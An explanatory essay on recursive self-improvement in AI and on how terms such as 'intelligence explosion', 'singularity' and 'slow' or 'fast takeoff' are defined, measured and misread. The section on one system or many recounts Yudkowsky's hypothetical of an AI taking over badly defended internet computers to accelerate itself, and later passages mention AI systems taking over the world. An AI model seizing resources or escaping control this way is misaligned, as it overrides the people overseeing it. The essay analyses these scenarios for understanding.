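# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and whether "intelligence explosion" can describe it

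## What "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which artificial intelligence helps build better AI, which then helps more. An intelligence explosion is the runaway rise in machine intelligence that such a loop might cause. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, though some writers define it by AI's effects on the world instead. The people who first used these terms were reasoning about hypothetical machines.

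AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022. AI systems now help to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments on them, and the leading companies talk more and more about having an AI design and build its own successor. People mostly use old terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff" to describe where this may lead, but it isn't obvious that these terms would tell a listener what had happened if an AI system did improve itself very quickly. Anyone who has to write or judge such a description needs to know what the terms assume.

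### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes him only a few lines, which break up like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
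4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his conclusion with the condition, but many later quotations leave the condition out.

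The first three steps hold up well once someone specifies what "better" is being compared with, as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better at design than every person can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. This establishes one pass through the loop.

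Step 4 requires machines to keep designing better machines without the gains running out. Good gives no reason to expect this. He had made the same inference in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that an "explosion" will "clearly" occur once a good enough machine is put to work designing a better one. In 1965 he changed "clearly" to "unquestionably" without adding a premise to support the stronger claim.

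Chalmers supplies the premise with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. Possible objections are that intelligence may have a ceiling, that more intelligent systems may not be better designers, and that returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

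With those last figures, where each gain is half the one before, every machine designs a better one, forever, but the series never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Everything in Good's first three steps can be true of such a series, though nobody would call it an explosion.

J. S. Hall makes a related point from a weaker assumption. Suppose people can, given enough time, build an AI equal to a person. That AI can then build another, since it can do whatever a person can. But it doesn't follow that either the person or the AI can improve itself without limit.

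Good's argument also holds at any speed, whether each better machine takes an afternoon or thirty years to build. To conclude that progress will be fast, Chalmers has to add the premise that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. He also has to assume that each machine does what it is capable of doing, so he sets aside what he calls defeaters: disasters, disinclination, and people or machines who prevent the next round.

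Good may still be right, since the returns may be more than large enough for an intelligence explosion. But the size of each step and the time it takes have to be found empirically, because they don't follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### How the other words arrived

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "explosive" before Good's paper, in his late-1940s work on how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his conclusion that there is a critical size for machines that build machines. Below that size, each machine makes something simpler than itself, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. In a 1951 passage included in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing expected that machine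 thinking would soon outstrip human powers once it had started, but he did not name this process.

"Singularity" also goes back to von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the word in a 1983 opinion article and popularized it with a 1993 essay. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but he himself used the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our existing models of the world would no longer hold. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, people closely coupled to computers, or biology.

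The phrase "recursive self-improvement" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "seed AI" for a program that its makers design from the outset to gain most of its intelligence by improving itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists "recursive self-enhancement" and faster hardware among the reasons why AIs might go far beyond the human level, and quickly by human standards. As Zhang and colleagues summarise his idea, self-improvement is recursive only if the system gets better at improving, not just at its tasks. A chess program that learns to play stronger chess has improved itself without getting any better at making chess programs. Ord uses the phrase far more loosely, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, and the disagreement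 over its meaning continues today.

"Takeoff" came into use for the transition, "hard" if it is sudden and "soft" if it is gradual. "Foom" means roughly the same as hard takeoff. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, suggests that the word imitates the sound of a substance instantly expanding to a huge volume. It became associated with a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to be abrupt and to happen in one place, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and spread over many places.

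Of all these words "singularity" has had the hardest life. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating technological change
- technology that speeds up the making of better technology
- Good's intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which nobody can predict
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity
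- a crisis that comes from growing complexity
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped growth curve
- progress whose rate becomes infinite in finite time

The last two are nearly opposites, because growth starts to slow at the inflexion point of an S-curve, while progress that becomes infinite in finite time keeps speeding up. Sandberg adds that a singularity may be local (one system or a small group) or global (the whole economy), and that it may run on any timescale from that of computers to that of history. He doubts that many people believe in the infinite version, but it has still done harm, because critics have taken "singularity" in its mathematical sense and dismissed the entire subject as unphysical.

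Some writers on AI abandoned the word "singularity". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) open their paper on the intelligence explosion by explaining which claims associated with the word they are not making, and according to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers now seldom use it.

### Mechanism, process and outcome

Much of the confusion goes away if one asks whether a speaker means a mechanism, a process or an outcome. For Zhang and colleagues, recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and the singularity is the end state. Given Sandberg's list, "superintelligence" is a safer name for the end state than "singularity". Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

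Zhang and colleagues call this a chain of causal dependencies, but the links are looser than that suggests. The mechanism can operate without starting the process, as in the series that stalls at 21 per cent. Even if the process starts, it may not reach the outcome. Ord points out that an explosion could level off far below the limits of intelligence because of the hardware, the training data or a flaw in the AI that began it. The outcome can also occur without the mechanism. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky himself now thinks people may produce large enough leaps by improving AI in the usual way, before recursive self-improvement gets going.

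People might call more than one process an explosion. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers says physics would stop this at some point. The designers get faster throughout this process, but they need not become any more intelligent.

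So if someone announces that a company "has recursive self-improvement", they are reporting only a mechanism, and perhaps a weak one. A listener who then expects superintelligence by the end of the year is also assuming the process, the outcome and a timetable.

### Kinds of growth

"Explosion" also suggests a pattern of growth, and everyday language is a poor guide to such patterns. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, like saving ten coins a month. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, like a savings account with a fixed interest rate. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising without limit, as if the bank kept raising the interest rate every month.

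In the table, each kind of growth starts at 100 and rises by the same amount in the first month. The last row extends an example from Ord, in which growth is 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 10 each month | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 220 |
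| Exponential | add 10% each month | 100 | 110 | 133 | 177 | 314 |
| Faster than exponential | add 10%, then 20%, then 30%... | 100 | 110 | 172 | 577 | about 31,000 |

After one month, nobody could tell the rows apart. After three months, the linear and exponential rows differ by only 3 points, too few for a rough measurement to detect.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, and it can be slow. Something that grows by 1 per cent a year grows exponentially and takes about seventy years to double. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but he also expected the more intelligent entities to create their successors on ever shorter timescales. If each generation brings the same percentage gain in less and less time, the growth is faster than exponential, and his phrase understates what he predicted.

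Faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity, either. The last row of the table becomes enormous, but its value is finite in every month, however far the table is extended. Growth that would reach infinity on a particular date is a narrower category, and Ord complains that a common way of modelling RSI conflates the two. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Even ordinary exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

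### How a word can fail

"Singularity" failed because it had several meanings, a problem it shares with many ordinary words. A manager who announces a biweekly meeting may mean twice a week or once every two weeks, and some of the staff will come on the wrong day. This kind of failure is the easiest to fix, because the manager only has to say which she meant.

A word can also presuppose something that the case lacks. "Overtime", for example, presupposes fixed hours. If a novelist with no fixed hours wrote until two in the morning, there is no sensible answer to how much overtime she worked, not even zero. A more careful definition of overtime won't help, because the problem is how novelists work. We have to drop the word and say that she wrote until two.

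Other terms can be applied only after the event. "The hottest day of the year" has a clear meaning, and every year has one, but on a sweltering afternoon in July nobody knows whether this is it. A forecaster can report the temperature and say that it is the highest so far this year, but she has to wait until the end of December to know whether it was the highest of the whole year.

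## How scenarios of rapid self-improvement are usually framed

To describe a takeoff, a writer has to decide when it starts, when it ends, who or what takes off, and how to measure the time it takes. Writers on AI make these four choices differently, often without saying so. As a result, two people who expect the same events on the same dates can disagree about whether the takeoff is slow or fast.

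### One system or many

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky set out much of his case in the essay *Hard takeoff* (2008).

Yudkowsky compares two ways of owning bonds. If you keep a constant sum in bonds, your total returns grow in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If you spend the returns on more bonds, growth is proportional to what you already have, dy/dt = my, and the result is compound interest, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking resembles the second investor, because each improvement is made to the system that produces the next one. Yudkowsky expects such a loop either to stop quickly, as improvements no longer lead to further ones, or to accelerate sharply, which he calls "FOOM". He compares a gentle takeoff to flying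 through a keyhole, because it would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

Yudkowsky also expects a jump for reasons that don't depend on self-improvement. He imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over all the badly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also runs on the added hardware. He expects the real "FOOM" at about the point where an AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it.

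The essay doesn't say when the takeoff would happen or how long it would last. Yudkowsky thinks bottlenecks and lucky finds would make any calculation of the path worthless, so he sticks to the qualitative prediction. A commenter called Phil objected that someone who can't calculate the path can't rule out a gentle one either. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems, just as one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth even though its exact path is hard to predict.

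This is a good reply if the range between petering out and going "FOOM" is narrow, but the essay never establishes that it is. As another commenter pointed out, m in the equation for compound interest can have any value, and no value divides fast from slow. An AI that improved itself by 5 per cent a year would do neither within the length of a person's career.

Hanson expected no AI project to get very far ahead of the others, but he has also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months. He sees this as the next in a series of ever faster modes of growth. The technology he has in mind is whole brain emulation, software that copies the workings of human brains. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the rapid growth happens in a single machine rather than across the economy.

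Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the pace and spread of AI progress affect who could do anything about it. If progress is gradual and spread out, people have time to test AIs slightly below the human level and get governments on board, but no single actor is in control, because the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states. If one system suddenly shoots ahead, there won't be much warning. Both scenarios combine speed with the number of contenders, but the two can vary independently, since one company could draw ahead of the world over ten years, or fifty companies could make the same advance together in a month.

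### Elapsed time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the clock first in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeoff starts when an AI is roughly at the human level and ends at strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intellectual abilities of present-day humanity. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his three speeds:

- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes to days

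(A takeoff that lasted three weeks would have no label.)

Bostrom proposes that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI starts to work on itself and doubles the total effort. Progress becomes twice as fast if the next improvement is no harder to find than the last, but stays at the same pace if the next one is twice as hard to find. Someone would have to measure both quantities before using the ratio to judge which of the three speeds is most likely.

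Bostrom chose these speeds because they differ in how much people could do in response. During a takeoff lasting decades, governments and other institutions could react and people could test each new system before the next arrives, but an afternoon would be too short for either. Some critics reply that if this is the concern, we should measure how much of the work needed to make these systems safe gets done before the takeoff ends, rather than how long the takeoff lasts.

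The start and end points are a bigger problem. AI Impacts says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Tobias Baumann expects AI to pass people in some fields long before others, so there would be no particular day when it became "human-level". He would rather track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises.

### Doublings of world output

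Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also looks to the economy. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) presents the dispute as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread across many people. He proposed a test that does not depend on when AI reaches human level. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast.

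"Slow" is a strange word for a scenario in which the world economy doubles in four years. That requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

Christiano expects this slow version because people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they make the thing itself. AI that can't yet double the economy in a year might still grow it by 50 per cent, and he thinks the gap between the two kinds of AI is more likely to be years than months.

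*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI might improve gradually for years but hardly affect the economy until it is almost good enough to transform it. Output would then shoot up without the four-year warning, and the test would classify the takeoff as fast even though the technology had developed slowly.

A reply beneath the same post tests this with arithmetic. Suppose AI workers can do everything human workers can, human output is about 100, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1, so the total was about 101. Total output therefore almost doubled in those four years, and any growth in human output completes the doubling, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

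But this result depends on the growth factor of three. Suppose AI output grows tenfold every year and human output is 100. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, which takes the total from 112.5 to 225. At the start of that year the economy was only an eighth larger than human output alone, so there was no earlier four-year doubling unless human output had nearly doubled, and the takeoff is fast. Whether a takeoff counts as fast therefore depends on how quickly AI's owners can put it to work, not just on the AI itself.

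Yudkowsky rejects this picture and expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. At the other extreme, some people doubt that AI will ever raise growth above about 30 per cent a year. Neither side expects statisticians to record a year in which output doubles, so the test concerns what happens before an event that neither expects.

### Shares of work and multiples of speed

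In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson distinguishes between a takeoff in what AI can do and a takeoff in its effects on the world. He measures capability by the share of human jobs that AI could do, weighted by their economic value. According to Alexander's review, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson predicts that this share will rise from 20 per cent to 100 per cent in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for this. Alexander agrees, noting that a continuous takeoff can still be dangerously fast.

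Davidson's three years and Bostrom's "months or years" cover different periods. Bostrom's begins when AI reaches the human level, which is roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson also measures what AI could do, and an AI that could do a fifth of all jobs might not yet be doing any of them.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story that follows one leading company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) summarise the plot in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. At the start of 2027, AI can perform research tasks under human direction. It then pursues open-ended research on its own, using thousands of processors, and finally learns to improve itself faster than people can follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues divide this progress into milestones, such as an AI that is better than the best human programmers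 and then one that is better than the best AI researchers. They give each milestone a research-speed multiplier. A multiplier of ten means that a company makes as much progress in one month with AI's help as it would in ten months without it.

Other writers count how many years of progress fit into a calendar year. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. Their definition covers only progress in AI, whereas MacAskill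 and Moorhouse are writing about science and technology in general. A company might make years of AI progress in a few months while clinical trials of new drugs take as long as they do now.

"Would otherwise take" also needs a baseline. *AI 2027* compares progress with what people would achieve without AI, whereas the best-known calculation by Chan and colleagues compares it with today's pace, which already includes AI's help. If AI now makes research one and a half times as fast, ten times today's pace is fifteen times the pace without AI, and a company could truthfully report either number.

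| Framing | Start | End | Clock | Who or what takes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI understands AI theory as researchers do | AI the world can't control | none given, but too fast for people to react | one AI system |
| Hanson | the present mode of growth | an economy that doubles in months | doubling time of the economy | the whole economy |
| Bostrom | AI roughly at the human level | AI far above humanity's combined abilities | calendar time | an AI system |
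| Christiano | none | the first one-year doubling | order in which doublings occur | the whole economy |
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of jobs | AI could do 100% of jobs | calendar time | AI in general |
| *AI 2027* | AI does research under human direction | AI improves itself faster than people can follow | calendar time and a speed multiplier | one leading company's AI |
| Years of progress per year | AI replaces much research labour | none | progress compared with a baseline pace | AI research, or all of science |

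### One case under several definitions

In an invented case, one company has an AI that matches human researchers in January 2028. A year later its AI is vastly superhuman, and no rival has anything close. The AI's test scores that year follow the already steepening trend of earlier years, without any jump. World output grows steadily, doubling over the four years from 2028 to 2031, and then doubles again in 2032.

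This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition because it lasts a year, but that depends on how two phrases are read. "Matches human researchers" has to mean roughly human-level in general, because an AI that is good only at research wouldn't mark the start of a takeoff as he defines it. "Vastly superhuman" has to mean far above all of humanity combined. If the AI is only far above any individual, the takeoff isn't over in January 2029 and we can't yet say how long it will last.

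By Christiano's definition the same takeoff is slow, because the four-year doubling ends in December 2031 and the first one-year doubling begins the next month. His condition that an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling also holds, if we compare the dates on which the periods end. Output doubles within the eight years to December 2031, and the first two-year doubling ends in about August 2032.

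The takeoff is also local, because one company leaves everyone else behind, and continuous, because it stays on trend. A continuous takeoff is roughly one you could have predicted by extrapolating past progress. The prediction depends on which period you extrapolate from. Someone extrapolating from the technology of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s. We stipulated the trend here, but a real report would have to name the measure and the years.

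It's harder to say whether Yudkowsky would call the takeoff hard. As he predicted, a single system has pulled ahead of the rest of the world. But it did so over the course of a year and without any discontinuity, and he doesn't specify how short a takeoff must be to count as hard. To apply Davidson's framing, we would need the date on which AI could first do a fifth of all jobs, which we don't have. We also can't say how many years' worth of progress happened in 2028 without first choosing a baseline.

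These people could all agree about what happened, because they are answering different questions whose answers can vary independently. If output had grown by only 3 per cent a year until the end of 2031 and then doubled in 2032, Christiano's test would give "fast", even if the AI's abilities on each day were the same as in the original story.

The labels also become available at very different times. No one can apply Christiano's label before the end of 2031, when the four-year doubling is complete. By then the company's AI has been vastly superhuman for almost three years. The label therefore can't help an official who has to make a decision in the summer of 2028.

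### The argument over "slow" and "fast"

A "slow takeoff" may well bring powerful AI sooner than a "fast" one, although many people who hear the term assume it means that powerful AI is a long way off. In one scenario, companies use AI to improve AI from 2026 on, output doubles over four years, and superintelligence arrives in 2030. In another, AI contributes little to its own development until 2038, when a breakthrough leads to superintelligence within a week. The slow takeoff, in the first scenario, produces superintelligence eight years before the fast one.

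One reason to expect this pattern is that in a gradual takeoff, today's AI already helps to make tomorrow's. A sudden takeoff usually means that nobody seriously applied AI to AI research until near the end, so the research went without years of help. Critics of the terms think they have caused specialists to waste a lot of time arguing, and worry that politicians who hear "slow" will conclude that they can wait.

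The most common suggestion is to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or to go back to "soft" and "hard". Others prefer "gradual" and "abrupt", or "continuous" and "discontinuous". These terms are less likely to mislead people about dates, but they have other problems. Some writers use "soft" for any takeoff that isn't hard. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry maintained by users of the forum LessWrong, defines a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades, which ties the term to calendar time again.

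A "smooth" takeoff can be short or long. Suppose it takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train an AI that transforms the economy, and 10³⁴ to train a superintelligence. Both numbers are so large that either AI might be many years away. But the second is only about three times the first, so a company that had trained the first AI might train the second a year later. Progress could then be smooth and the takeoff short, even if it didn't begin for many years.

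Some people object to any pair of labels because a choice between two words carries very little information and people disagree about where to draw the line. One speaker may call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, and another if it lasts more than six months. These critics would rather have speakers name a start and an end and estimate the time between them. For example, someone worried about whether governments will act might estimate the time from when senior officials realise what is coming to when a group of AI systems could take over the world if it tried. Both points are also vague, but it is clear why the time between them matters.

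This last proposal seems right to me as far as descriptions go.

 A speaker who gives a start, an end and a number of months can leave the adjective out, and nobody will miss it.

### How researchers talk about it

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss what they expect, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five were from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the results are a better guide to the range of opinion among interested people than to what the field as a whole believes.

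Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes on parts of research projects and eventually runs whole projects by itself. Beyond that point, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path that needs only steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

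Interview participants gave three explanations for this split. Company researchers said they had seen firsthand how earlier objections failed one after another. Sceptics said that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate, and some participants added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. All three explanations may be true regardless of who is right about the obstacles.

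According to Field and colleagues, participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, and only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion". However, the interviewers gave participants a definition when a term first came up, which weakens this as evidence of a shared vocabulary. The paper also defines an intelligence explosion in two ways. In one, AI builds better AI, faster each time, leading to "exponential growth" in capabilities. In the other, the result is "explosive growth" beyond our comprehension. Exponential growth can be as slow as 1 per cent a year, so someone could reasonably expect the first but not the second.

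One company researcher defended the often-mocked term "singularity" because he couldn't foresee what would happen after something began improving itself so quickly. Another thought self-improvement is much more gradual than people imagine when they treat it as something that isn't happening today but that somebody will one day get working. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the same disagreement about present-day research. Some observers see AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more like the move from paper to spreadsheets. People who disagree about this will also disagree about whether a takeoff has already started.

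Outsiders may have trouble checking whether AI is rapidly improving itself. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected AI that can do AI research to stay inside the companies that build it, and only a fifth expected companies to release it to the public.

A year after these interviews, in September 2026, 22 researchers signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026), the last three signed in a personal capacity.

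The paper focuses on software improvements, though Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also describes feedback loops involving chip technology and chip production. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, the length of a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

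They then work out how quickly progress might accelerate once AI does all the research. Better software alone now doubles the efficiency of companies' AI training about every four and a half months. Based on past estimates of how much progress extra research brings, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

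This result holds only if AI does all of the research, the returns to research stay at their estimated level, and nothing else gets in the way. Chan and colleagues list possible obstacles: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs, which can last three months or more. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Even if every condition holds, the five-week figure describes the pace about a year and a half after full automation, so a summary that omits this delay greatly exaggerates the forecast.

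The only forecasting researcher Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more concrete you make a threshold in advance, the less it has to do with the abstract danger that prompted it. Chan and colleagues face the same problem. They want governments to collect figures that would reveal the onset of an intelligence explosion, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of efficiency improvements. But they concede in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure is tricky, and they leave it for future work.

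## Step one: say what is improving what

Before anyone can measure self-improvement, they have to say what does the improving and what it improves. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't settle either question. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, collected research papers with the phrase or a close variant in their titles or abstracts. They found 173, of which 106 had come out since the start of September 2026, and looked closely at 90 experiments whose authors call their own system an example of RSI. In 52 of these, the system changes part of itself, such as its code or memory. In 25 it changes a component that it later uses, and in the remaining 13 it improves something separate. So about one in seven of these self-improving systems improves something else. (An AI assistant did most of the sorting. On its first pass it got about a fifth of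 the answers wrong in a sample that people checked, so the counts are approximate.)

### Four definitions of RSI

People use the term in at least four senses:

- A technology helps to improve itself. Engineers design computer chips on computers, so chips have done this for decades.
- AI helps to make better AI, whether people still do most of the work or none of it. Ord uses the term this way.
- A technology has fully automated its own improvement. Favaro and Clark give this definition in *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay that Anthropic published in June 2026.
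- A system improves its capacity to improve, not just its performance. This is Yudkowsky's sense.

The broadest definition covers almost every technology people have ever had, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it isn't much use. RSI has been going on for years by Ord's definition, but it hasn't happened yet by Favaro and Clark's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) summarises the stages in the Anthropic essay: people write all the code, then chatbots help them, then agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps) write code by themselves, then agents delegate work to other agents, and finally agents design and train their own successors. The essay places today's practice at the delegation stage.

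In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in current systems. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers noted that coding agents following engineers' instructions are a long way from agents that manage the whole effort. These observers and OpenAI could still agree on all the facts.

Full automation and a growing capacity to improve can also occur without each other. A chess program that trains by playing against itself needs no help once it is running, so it has arguably automated its own improvement, but its capacity to improve stays the same. If an AI instead helps a team build a better AI, which then helps the same team even more, the capacity to improve rises each time, although people still direct every project.

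Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, made a similar distinction in 2015. As Zhang and colleagues describe his scheme, some programs change their own code without becoming better at anything, as certain computer viruses do. Others improve their performance by a fixed method, which leads to diminishing returns. Only a program that improves the method itself has what he calls strong RSI. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current systems in the second group and think no deployed system has convincingly gone beyond it.

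### Four things the term runs together

Cunningham and colleagues note that people often use the term RSI inconsistently. To avoid confusion, they focus on whether an acceleration in AI capabilities sustains itself, and they define this alongside three related ideas:

- A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow.
- AI research is automatable when AI can, by itself and at the same cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers.
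- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training.
- An intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

AI has long been part of feedback loops, so saying that one exists tells readers little. The claim that research can be automated is much bigger, but it is about what AI could do, and a company might still keep its human researchers because the law requires it or because it is slow to change.

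Even if a company handed all its research over to AI, progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate. It could slow down if each discovery is harder to make than the last. Acceleration also doesn't require full automation, because a fixed staff of human researchers could make faster and faster progress if each new AI helped them enough.

Suppose a company doubles its computing power and its AI then improves twice as fast. This isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because the company bought an outside input. To find out whether the acceleration sustains itself, we would need to know how fast the AI would have improved with the old amount of computing power.

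These distinctions are an improvement on "RSI", but the strict definition of an intelligence explosion may mislead the many people who use the phrase for a rapid, finite acceleration. If they are told that no intelligence explosion is occurring, they may be reassured even while such an acceleration is under way. The four terms also don't specify the system's boundary, which we need to know before we can call an input "outside".

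### What the "self" is

OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", according to the blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A model can't do any work before it exists, so an earlier or unfinished version must have helped to make the finished one. OpenAI's description makes sense if "itself" refers to a series of models, but a reader could easily take it to mean a single program modifying itself.

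Some programs edit their own code and then run the edited version. This is harder for a language model to do to itself, because its abilities depend largely on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have complete access to their own workings. Programs that edit themselves therefore usually edit the ordinary code around a model.

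In another common arrangement, one model helps build a different one. The old model is no better afterwards, and its makers may soon retire it. "AI improves its successor" would be a more accurate headline than "AI improves itself", though it is still misleading if people did most of the work.

The improving system can also be larger than any single model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI that rewrites itself, and that a spread-out arrangement of agents, people and machines could do it too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that recursive improvement could take many forms, and that one of them, in which AI selects or creates better training data for the next generation of models, is plausibly happening already. AI can also contribute by improving code and chip designs or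 by working in large groups of agents. On this structural reading, the "self" is the whole arrangement through which current AI contributes to future AI, and every model in it may be replaceable.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks the word hides where the judgement comes from. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), he starts from Chen, Wang and Qu's observation that anyone who builds an improvement loop is betting that an automatic signal can stand in for human judgement. Something has to produce that signal, which separates better versions from worse ones, and something has to change it when it no longer helps. Salvaggio expects a closed loop without new input to behave like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl.

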